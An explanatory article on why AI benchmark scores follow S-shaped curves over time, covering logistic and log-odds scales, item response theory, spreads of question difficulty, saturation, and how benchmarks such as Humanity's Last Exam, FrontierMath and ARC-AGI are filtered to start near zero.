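# Why AI benchmark scores trace S-curves, and what those curves show about capability

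## Benchmark scores and the S-shaped curve

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. A model's accuracy is the percentage of items it gets right. Because every model is tested on the same items under the same rule, scores from different years can go on one chart, and these charts have become a common way to track AI progress.

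On many AI benchmarks, the best score traces an S over time. It stays low for a while, climbs steeply, then levels off somewhere short of 100 percent. People disagree about what the levelling off means. Accuracy cannot pass 100 percent, and designers of new benchmarks usually choose items that current models get wrong. Scores would therefore tend to flatten somewhat at both ends whether progress in the underlying ability was speeding up, holding steady or slowing.

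### From answers to a chart

A typical progress chart shows each model as a dot, with release date on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Most dots are below the frontier score, which is the best score any model has reached by a given date. A line through the frontier scores therefore never falls, even when a new model scores poorly.

The S-curve runs between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score expected from blind guessing, which is about zero on a coding task and 25 percent on multiple-choice questions with four options. The ceiling is the highest attainable score, which is 100 percent, or less if some questions are faulty. Before comparing benchmarks, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. On a four-option test, an accuracy of 40 percent becomes 20 percent.

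Each dot is also less exact than it looks. A model's answers vary from run to run, so Epoch AI runs most models on GPQA Diamond, a science test, 16 times and plots the average with an error bar. The wording of the prompt and the randomness setting can also shift a score, and the people who run benchmarks often don't report those details. Many dots come from the companies that built the models, but when Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA figures with its independent runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, most agreed closely.

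### Three frontier series

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced the test now known as MMLU. It has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with 14,079 questions in its test set. Three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were on the flat bottom of the S-curve. They scored between 24.9 and 26.0 percent, about what guessing would produce. The 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9 percent, and the best model tested, UnifiedQA, scored 48.9 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at roughly 89.8 percent.

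Scores rose quickly in the middle of the curve. DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.6 percent in March 2022. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced it, notes that expert forecasters had expected only 63.4 percent by June 2023. By April 2026 an Anthropic model scored 92.67 percent on a version of the test in 14 languages other than English, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of the company's results. Scores on a translated test don't strictly belong to the same series, but they give a fair idea of how well the best models were doing by then.

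GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its designers kept only questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39 percent when the test came out in late 2023. The site There's An AI For That lists 93.2 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and 94.4 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 percent in September 2026, the highest published score according to the software company Vellum.

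Counting questions makes the flattening easier to see. GPT-4 missed about 121 of the 198, GPT-5.2 Pro missed 13 or 14, and GPT-6 Astra missed about 8. The best score rose by five or six questions in the nine months to September 2026, when it could have risen by at most 14.

The third series measures programming. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model receives a report and the project's code and has to edit the code to fix the problem. The best model tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent.

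In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, after working with 93 software developers to remove unfair or impossible ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how scoring works. A program runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and must pass after the edit. Tests in the second group passed before the edit and must still pass, to check that the edit broke nothing else. A task counts as solved only if both groups pass.

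GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of these tasks, compared with 16 percent of the original set, so its score doubled with no change in the model. A line from Claude 2's 1.96 percent to GPT-4o's 33.2 percent would therefore combine the effects of better models and a different choice of tasks.

From there the record on SWE-bench Verified climbed to 74.9 percent by about August 2025, then slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reported a gain of six points over the previous six months, to 80.9 percent. The record then jumped 13 points within a few months, although in February the curve could reasonably have seemed to be leveling off. R&D World (2026) lists 93.9 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, reports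 96.0 percent. Part of the late rise may reflect memorization, since OpenAI had found that leading models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training.

These series rarely reach the ceiling, because people stop reporting them first. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers three other versions of SWE-bench but not Verified. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, now lists GPQA Diamond and a harder successor to MMLU under "Legacy Evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

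This pattern is not new. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU partly because models had taken less than a year to pass human level on GLUE, a language test from 2018, and had then reached it about as fast on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder replacement. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* overlays many such tests on one chart and shows that scores on the newer ones are also nearing the top.

### The logistic curve and log-odds

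The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−x). It is close to 0 when x is a large negative number, exactly one half when x is 0, and close to 1 when x is a large positive number. At the far left it grows almost exponentially, and its height multiplies by about 2.7 each time x increases by 1. At the far right, the gap between the curve and 1 shrinks by about the same factor with each step.

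The inflection point is where the curve is steepest and its growth begins to slow. On the logistic curve, this is at x = 0, halfway up. A rise of 0.1 in x adds about 2.5 percentage points near the inflection point, 0.9 of a point around 90 percent, and only 0.1 of a point around 99 percent. On a four-option test, the curve starts at 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing, so its inflection point is at 62.5 percent, midway between 25 and 100 percent.

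Epidemics are the textbook example of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how infections multiply while most people are still healthy, then tail off as the disease runs out of people to infect. Benchmark scores level off as the best model runs out of items it still gets wrong. The supply of those items depends on who wrote the test, which is one reason to be careful with the comparison.

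Plotting log-odds instead of accuracy can straighten the S-curve. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model with 90 percent accuracy has odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They have no upper or lower limit, and if accuracy follows a logistic curve in x, they equal x and so plot as a straight line.

| Accuracy | Odds of success | Log-odds |
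|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | about −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 4.6 |

The nine points from 90 to 99 percent cover slightly more distance in log-odds than the forty points from 50 to 90.

On SWE-bench Verified, the "slow" six months from 74.9 to 80.9 percent were a gain of 0.35 in log-odds. The later step from 93.9 to 96.0 percent was only about a third as large in percentage points, but it was a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. It also removed a larger share of the remaining failures, about a third compared with about a quarter. So "progress slowed near the top" can be true on one scale and false on another, for the same models and the same answers, though this doesn't prove that log-odds are the right scale for ability.

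### Two readings of a flattening curve

Some people attribute the flattening to AI itself rather than to the test. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, an essay in the newsletter Splained, examines a GPQA Diamond chart that the business professor Ethan Mollick shared. It concludes that a logistic curve fits the data better than an exponential one, and that the chart, taken at face value, is evidence of slowing improvement. The essay then acknowledges that models may simply have become too good for the test, and turns to another benchmark.

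*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete. METR had reported that this length had grown exponentially since 2019 and placed any inflection point far in the future, but on the fitted curve, that point has already passed. Task length isn't capped at 100 percent as a benchmark score is, so a slowdown there would be harder to blame on the scale. However, the finding depends on which curve one fits, and on data that stop in early 2026 at the latest.

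The other reading is that the test is running out of questions that top models still get wrong. A benchmark is called saturated when top models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, an interview about the university's yearly AI Index, gives the example of ImageNet, an image recognition test on which the best accuracy was 91 percent in 2021 and rose by 0.1 of a percentage point in 2022. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) likewise finds top systems bunched at near-identical scores on many widely used tests. In June 2026 Anthropic described AIME, a school mathematics competition that had been a popular benchmark a year earlier, as "now saturated".

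ImageNet scores flattened at 91 percent, nine points below a perfect score. The benchmark's true ceiling may have been well below 100 percent, or image recognition may have stalled, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

It helps more to compare several tests over the same months. Between April and September 2026, the top score on GPQA Diamond rose from about 94.5 to 96.0 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Anthropic's July system card gives scores of 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9 percent for the model of that name. GPT-6 Astra holds the top score on both tests, and most of the difference between the two trends comes from how hard each test's items are relative to what models can do. It would be rash to conclude from the GPQA Diamond scores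 that AI had nearly stopped improving, or from the ARC-AGI-3 scores that general ability had tripled in two months.

That does not make the first reading wrong in general. AI progress could slow while benchmarks saturate, and an accuracy chart would be a poor instrument for noticing. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the underlying point: because scores must stay between 0 and 100 percent, the relation between a model's capability and its score ends up S-shaped. A chart of scores over time therefore combines two things, how fast ability grows and how ability turns into a percentage. Its slope at any date is the product of the two:

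*points gained per month = points per unit of ability × units of ability gained per month*

If the relation is logistic and the floor is zero, the first factor equals p(1 − p), where p is accuracy written as a fraction. This factor is 0.25 at 50 percent accuracy and about 0.038 at 96 percent. Models improving at a constant rate would therefore gain points about six and a half times more slowly at 96 percent than at 50 percent, so a slowdown of that size on a chart would not be evidence that improvement had slowed. A larger slowdown might be. Interpreting an S-curve therefore requires estimating how much of its shape comes from the scale and how much from the models.

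## How a spread of question difficulty produces an S

Suppose an AI model correctly answers every question whose difficulty is below its ability and fails every harder one. Its accuracy is then the share of questions below its ability. As models improve, the score climbs quickly where many questions have similar difficulty and slowly where there are few.

A 100-item test could have its range of difficulty divided into six equal steps containing 2, 14, 34, 34, 14 and 2 items, which is roughly a bell curve. If the best model moves up one step a year, its score goes from 0 to 2, 16, 50, 84, 98 and 100. Ability grows by the same amount every year, but the score rises slowly at the start and end because the test has few very easy items and few very hard ones.

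The general rule is:

*accuracy = share of items easier than the model's ability*

The points per unit of ability in the earlier formula for a chart's slope are therefore the density of items at the model's level, meaning the share of the test's items per unit of difficulty. If this density has a single peak inside the range of difficulty, the score rises fastest at that peak, and steady progress traces an S. The S doesn't have to be symmetrical. On a test with many fairly easy items and a long tail of hard ones, the score climbs early and then gains the last points slowly.

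Making every question one step harder would delay the whole curve by a year, even with no change in the models. Wright describes the same problem with school marks in *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, noting that 100 percent could mean that the pupil was clever or that the test was easy.

### The chance of solving one item

Real models are less tidy. They miss some easy items, solve some hard ones and can answer the same item differently from one run to the next. Item response theory, which statisticians developed for educational and aptitude tests, therefore replaces the sharp cut-off with a probability:

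*P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(ability − b)))*

P is the chance that a model gets the item right. The model's ability is latent, meaning researchers can't observe it directly and infer it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The other three quantities describe the item.

The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability. When ability equals b, the chance of success is halfway between the guessing level and certainty.

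The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. On a four-option question with a = 1, it goes from 29 to 96 percent as ability moves from three units below b to three units above. With a = 3, the same rise takes two units instead of six. When a is very low, the curve is almost flat, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that even some strong models then fail the question.

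The guessing floor, c, is the chance that a model with almost no ability answers correctly. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, explained it by supposing that a test-taker knows the answer with probability K and otherwise guesses, succeeding with probability c. The total chance of success is then K + (1 − K)c, which equals c + (1 − c)K. If K follows a logistic curve, this is the formula above. Birnbaum added that the formula could still fit well even if people don't guess this way.

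An earlier version, in Lord's *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952), had no guessing floor and used the cumulative bell curve where Birnbaum used the logistic curve. After rescaling, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point everywhere, so the choice between them rarely matters.

In 1960 Georg Rasch proposed a simpler model, with no guessing and the same discrimination for every item. The log-odds of a right answer then equal ability minus difficulty. Birnbaum doubted that all items had the same discrimination. In results from five tests and a sample of 3,805 people, the items' correlations with the total score varied at least five times as much as chance would explain.

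The doubt seems justified for language models too. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the formula to eight safety benchmarks, counting safe responses as correct answers, and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each one. A guessing floor improved the fit on only one of the eight. Discrimination also seems to depend on wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translations of the same mathematics questions and found that the correlation between a question's discrimination in one language and in another averaged only 0.10.

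If *a* grows without limit, every model above the item's difficulty solves it and every model below fails it. This is the rule this section began with, and Birnbaum treated it as the extreme case of the formula.

### From single items to a whole benchmark

A benchmark's expected accuracy is the average of P over its n items:

*accuracy = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n*

Lord analyzed this for tests taken by people and concluded that the relation between score and ability must be curved. Each item's curve is nearly flat where ability is far below or far above the item's difficulty, so the sum of the curves also flattens at both ends. The bend is strongest when the items are equally difficult and closely correlated. It can be negligible if the items suit the group tested and are not too closely correlated, and Lord held that equal gains in score correspond to equal gains in ability only in that case.

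The width of the S depends on how widely difficulty varies across items and how gradually each item's own curve rises. If difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and every item's curve is a cumulative bell curve with the same discrimination a and no guessing floor, the average is also a cumulative bell curve, with standard deviation √(s² + 1/a²). For s = 2 and a = 1, that is about 2.24, so most of the width comes from the spread of difficulty. With s = 0 and a = 1, the width is still 1, so identical items can also produce an S, provided that each one's chance of success rises gradually.

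So very different tests can have the same curve. On one test, a model might always get an item right if its ability exceeds the item's difficulty and always get it wrong otherwise, with difficulties that follow a logistic distribution. On another, every item might have a = 1, b = 0 and no guessing. Accuracy on both tests is the logistic function of ability. The answers to individual items would distinguish the two tests, because a model scoring 50 percent on the first gets the same half right every time, while on the second it has a 50 percent chance of getting each item right.

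Real benchmarks differ considerably in width. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have their midpoint at about 145 on Epoch's capability index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Raising a score from 20 to 80 percent takes a gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. If models gained a steady ten index points a year, that rise would take three and a half years on WeirdML and about 16 months on ARC-AGI. The ARC-AGI chart would look like a breakthrough, even though the same models were improving at the same pace.

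Lord (1952) found in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test* that a test of varied difficulty separates people near any one level of ability less well than a test whose items all suit that level. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* applies this to AI: 1,000 questions of similar difficulty would distinguish models very finely within a narrow range, while 1,000 varied questions would cover a wide range with noisier results. Designers who want to compare current models precisely therefore have a reason to use questions of similar difficulty, which produce a short, steep curve.

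### Steady, accelerating and slowing ability

The next example keeps the test fixed and varies the pace of progress. Accuracy is always the logistic function of ability, which starts at −4. After t years, ability is −4 + t if progress is steady, −4 + 0.25t² if it accelerates and −4 + 2.5√t if it slows.

| Year | Steady ability | Accelerating ability | Slowing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
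| 1 | 4.7% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 38.6% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 14.8% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| 6 | 88.1% | 99.3% | 89.3% |
| 7 | 95.3% | | |
| 8 | 98.2% | | |

All three columns are S-shaped because the yearly gains grow and later shrink. The S is faint in the slowing case, where scores rise 16 points in the first year, 20 in each of the next two and 6 in the last.

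In the accelerating case, ability grows by 0.25 units in the first year and 2.75 in the sixth, the largest gain of any year. Yet the score rises only about 9 points in the sixth year, after rising 40 the year before. Someone watching the chart could easily conclude that progress had slowed when it was fastest.

The score's inflection point is no more reliable as a sign that growth in ability is slowing. It comes at about 56 percent accuracy when ability accelerates, 50 percent when it grows steadily and 35 percent when its growth slows. In the accelerating case, the score has an inflection point even though ability keeps speeding up to the end.

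The columns differ in detail. When ability growth accelerates, accuracy stays flat for a long time and then jumps from 15 to 90 percent in two years, while slowing growth makes accuracy rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. Converting accuracy to log-odds would recover each ability path exactly, but only because this example defines accuracy as a logistic function of ability.

On a real benchmark, nobody knows in advance how difficulty is spread across the questions. The accelerating column could also come from models improving at a constant rate on a test with three quarters of its questions bunched into two neighbouring steps of difficulty. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about the questions, and even then, whether improvement counts as "steady" depends on the unit of ability, which is partly a convention.

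### When no S appears

The limits at 0 and 100 percent are not enough to produce an S. Suppose the 100-item test had the same number of items in each of its six steps. Under steady progress, the score would rise in a straight line, by about 17 points a year, with a sharp corner at each end. Epoch AI starts from this shape, with a flat floor, a straight rise and a flat ceiling, and uses the S-curve as a smooth approximation to it. Items whose chance of success rises gradually would round off the corners, leaving a weak S with a long straight middle.

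If the steps contained 50, 25, 13, 6, 4 and 2 items, from easiest to hardest, the score would go from 0 to 50, 75, 88, 94, 98 and 100. Each year's gain would be smaller than the one before, so there would be no slow start. If the order were reversed, the score would rise by more each year until it reached 100 percent.

Two clusters of difficulty can produce two steps. If half the items have difficulty −3 and half have difficulty 3, with a = 2 and no guessing, the score passes 25 percent when ability reaches −3 and 44 percent at −2. It rises only from 49.1 to 50.9 percent between −1 and 1, then reaches 75 percent at 3 and 94 percent at 4. If ability improved steadily by one unit a year, the two years between −1 and 1 would add less than two points, and the chart would look as if progress had stopped halfway. Clusters that are close together merge into a single S. For two equal clusters, this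 happens when the gap between them is less than about 2.6 divided by a, or 1.3 units in this example.

A test of near-identical items produces a jump in scores if each item has high discrimination (a). With a = 10, accuracy rises from 10 to 90 percent within 0.44 units of ability, a gap that a single new model could cover. With a = 1, the same rise takes 4.4 units and traces an ordinary S.

If ability stops rising, scores level off, whether they are low or high. On the test in the table, the score would stay at 27 percent if ability stalled at −1, and at 95 percent if it stalled at 3. Only the plateau at 95 percent looks like saturation. When scores level off halfway up, models may have stopped improving, or the test may have few items at the level they have reached.

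*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such gaps are common. The researchers estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark's range to run from 0 to 1. Eight benchmarks had a gap covering at least a tenth of the range. The widest, 22 percent, was in AMC23, a set of 40 questions from a mathematics contest. Having more items doesn't always prevent wide gaps. The programming test HumanEval has 164 items and a gap of 16.5 percent.

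Sun and colleagues also proved that if an improvement is confined to a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between items, the benchmark can miss it entirely, however many times it is rerun. That is a worst case, because under the item response formula higher ability raises the chance of success on every item at least slightly, so a gap would normally slow the score's rise without stopping it. A second test with items inside the gap would help show whether a slow or flat score comes from the gap or from a stall in ability.

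### Measured difficulties

The shape of a real benchmark's curve therefore depends on how widely the difficulty of its questions is spread, which several groups have tried to measure. The largest of these studies, Paquin and Jain's *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), used the answers of 1,000 openly available models to 14,042 MMLU questions. Question difficulty ranged from −5.00 to 7.12, with a standard deviation of 2.24, while model ability ranged only from −2.02 to 3.14, with a standard deviation of 1.03. The questions were thus spread more than twice as widely as the models, which should produce a slow, broad curve.

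The difficulty estimates were stable. When Paquin and Jain fitted two random halves of the models separately, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. However, many of the 1,000 models were closely related, and together they covered only 50 combinations of model family and size. Difficulties far above 3.14 are extrapolations, since no model in the sample was that able. Some questions with estimates that high may have wrong answer keys.

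The formula gives each model a single ability, which seems to be a fair approximation on MMLU. Paquin and Jain estimated one ability from the science and mathematics questions and another from all the other questions, and the two correlated at 0.965.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, has a lopsided spread of difficulty. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested 29 models on 513 of its questions. Estimated difficulties ran from −2.06 to 5.67 with a median of 0.41, leaving a long tail of hard questions. The exact numbers shifted each time they restarted the fit, but the general pattern held. They had to leave out 85 questions that every model missed, so the true tail is probably longer. With this spread, steady progress would produce an S that levels off more gradually than it took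 off.

A theorem-proving benchmark had a similar cluster of very hard problems. *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models* (2025) rated the difficulty of theorems on a scale with a maximum of 1. Ratings below the maximum followed a rough bell curve around 0.6, and a separate group of theorems was rated 1. The bell curve would produce an S, but the score would not reach 100 percent until models could also prove the theorems rated 1.

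*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) found that item difficulty rarely exceeded 1.0 across 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, while the ability of the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, was well above 3.0. By that estimate, the leading models had already passed nearly all the items and were on the flat top of the curve. These findings seem to contradict the MMLU results, but the two studies used different models and fitted their scales separately, so a difficulty of 1.0 in one need not match 1.0 in the other. We can only compare where the models stand relative to the items within each study.

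The choice of models can also change the apparent shape of the spread. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) measured how often image-recognition models classified each ImageNet picture correctly. Reproducing the results required a U-shaped spread, with most images either very easy or very hard. A single typical difficulty did not fit, nor did a steady decline from many easy images to few hard ones. If the difficulties really had a U-shaped spread, the score curve would have a long plateau between two climbs. But the models were variants of one design, ResNet-18, and probably had similar abilities. For such a group, most images will look either trivial or impossible even if the underlying difficulties are spread smoothly.

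For most of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues chose 12 models that differed widely in strength. On ten of the 25 benchmarks, question difficulty was far from evenly spread, meaning that the average item would have to move by at least a tenth of the range to make the spread even. GPQA Diamond, the science test discussed earlier, came closer to even, and its largest gap was under 7 percent. Twelve models is a small sample, though Sun and colleagues found that leaving out any one changed little. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulties estimated from tens or even hundreds of models can be much less precise than those estimated from large groups of people, and that running the same model repeatedly doesn't add new test-takers.

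Under the formula, more ability never lowers the chance of a right answer, but some questions don't follow this pattern. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted questions by difficulty and tracked accuracy as models grew. On the easiest questions, accuracy rose, dipped and then improved steadily. On the hardest, it fell to nearly zero, below the guessing level, apparently because the models chose tempting wrong options. An average over such questions can have dips and flat stretches that no spread of difficulty would explain.

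Human ratings of difficulty are a poor substitute for these measurements. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings for 2,000 mathematics questions with difficulties estimated from the answers of 35 models, and found a rank correlation of only 0.34. Questions that seem evenly spread in difficulty to the people who wrote them may be bunched together or have many gaps in difficulty for AI models, and the writers can find this out only by running models on the test.

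## Why new benchmarks start near zero

Benchmark designers can't easily tell how hard a question will be for AI models just by reading it. Some therefore test questions on the best available models before publishing a benchmark, and discard those the models answer correctly. Others look for kinds of tasks that current models handle badly. In both cases, the low first score on a progress chart is largely a result of how the designers chose the questions, which partly explains the curve's flat start.

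### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes an explicit filter of this kind. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI asked academics for original questions with short, checkable answers and offered $500,000 in prizes. Nearly 1,000 people contributed.

Before a contributor could submit a question, a program put it to several leading models. Every question went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer advanced only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could advance even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

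Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded and refined these questions, and the organisers approved a final set of 2,500.

Four models that had been used to filter the questions still scored above zero on the finished test: 2.7 percent for GPT-4o, 4.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0 percent for o1. The best launch score was 13.4 percent, from o3-mini on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. They also thought that models could plausibly pass 50 percent by the end of 2025. *ReThinker* (February 2026) gives about 25.4 percent for Grok 4, a 2025 model, roughly three times o1's score.

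### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, with more than 70 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. Scores started low because of the kind of problem Epoch AI asked for. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), written by one of the contributors, describes about 300 problems in three tiers, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. At the launch in late 2024, models solved 2 percent. The organisers expected scores to stay below 5 percent for years, but within months models were solving between 10 and 25 percent. GPT-5 led with 24.83 percent in September 2025, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

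Epoch AI responded with Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. Each answer is a single exact number, typically of 20 digits or more, so guessing earns a score of zero. Epoch AI suggested that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that the research system of that name had solved 23 of the 48 problems that remained after excluding two public samples. That was a record, but the system could call its underlying models an unlimited number of times, so the result isn't directly comparable with an ordinary run of a single model.

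OpenAI's access to the benchmark also complicates the early scores. *Thinking Machines* (2025) notes that the company could see nearly all the problems and solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch AI held back for independent testing. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the material it could see.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to be easy for humans and hard for AI. Their designers try to build in the difficulty for AI, then filter the puzzles by checking whether ordinary people can solve them, rather than by testing them on models.

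In ARC-AGI-2, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that computers could solve many tasks in the first version by searching through huge numbers of possible rules. Teams in a 2020 contest together solved 49 percent of its private tasks, mostly this way. The new tasks combine several rules or steps to make such searches less useful. The designers tried out 1,848 candidate test grids on 407 people, and a task stayed in consideration only if at least two people solved some part of it within two attempts.

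The same systems scored much lower when the tasks changed. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, scored 53.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The score of the program that won the 2020 contest fell from 17.0 to 1.6 percent.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the yearly contest scored 24.03 percent in 2025 and 91.25 percent in December 2026.

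ARC-AGI-3 replaced static grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), staff at the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the series, tested 414 candidate games and kept 135, of which 25 are public and 110 private. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. Programs also played up to a million random moves per game to check that luck alone could not beat any level after the introductory one. The Foundation deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones.

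When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent on the private games used for the leaderboard. The scores were low partly because of how the models had to play. With software that researchers at Duke University had written to guide it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 percent on one game but stayed at zero on another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to running it without two settings, one that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and one that condenses long histories.

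The Foundation now publishes results both with and without such features. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions and 99.9 percent with its developer's memory features on, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 held the standard record at 81.2 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the extra features. Even under standard conditions, the best score rose from near zero to about 80 percent in less than nine months.

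*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, lists a score of 13 percent for ARC-AGI-3, more than 25 times the best score at launch. The 13 percent dates from a 2025 trial before the launch, which used three hidden games and was won by a purpose-built search program. The launch scores come from general-purpose models on different games, so a chart that combined the two would wrongly suggest that AI had become much worse.

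### Why designers want a low start

New benchmarks start near zero mainly because their designers want room to measure improvement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a benchmark already dead if the top model scores 80 percent on the first day, and recommends a starting accuracy between 0.1 and 10 percent. It also cites a rule of thumb from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, that questions should be so hard that models would still score zero if they became three times better.

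A low start also gives a benchmark a longer useful life. In the earlier example of steady progress, the score took seven years to rise from 2 to 95 percent. If it had started at 50 percent, it would have reached 95 percent in three years.

Not all of the extra years are useful, though. In that example, the score stayed below 10 percent for more than a year and a half, and during that time it could barely separate one model from another. The same problem appeared with ARC-AGI. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 beat the smaller o3-mini by 53.0 to 34.5 percent, but both scored 3.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5 percent on the newer test as noise. They say they aimed for a wider range of informative scores, which a test full of impossible tasks would not provide.

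Low scores also attract attention. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, The Decoder, an AI news site, led its coverage with the $2 million in prizes and the fact that every leading model had scored below 1 percent. In its own summary, the Foundation compares that figure with 100 percent for humans, which means that at least two of ten people finished each game, not that a typical person finished them all. A test on which models scored 60 percent would have been less newsworthy, though it would be unfair to conclude that designers make tests hard for publicity.

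### What filtering does to the score

Filtering against a model makes that model look worse than it is. Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate questions. A model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of the first 500, and a 2 percent chance of solving each of the other 500. On the full set, it would score about 26 percent:

*(500 × 0.5 + 500 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.26*

The designer runs the model once and keeps only the questions it fails. About 250 of the first group and 490 of the second survive, 740 in all. The model's recorded score on these is zero, because that is how the designer chose them. But if the same model takes the new test again, its expected score is about 18 percent:

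*(250 × 0.5 + 490 × 0.02) / 740 ≈ 0.18*

The model was unlucky on 250 of the questions in the first run, and its luck evens out in the second. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A chart that started from the recorded zero would show an 18-point rise even though the model hadn't improved.

Requiring several failures in a row weeds out most of the unlucky questions:

| Failures required | Questions kept | Expected score on a fresh run |
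|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 18.2% |
| 2 | 605 | 11.9% |
| 4 | 492 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 409 | 2.1% |

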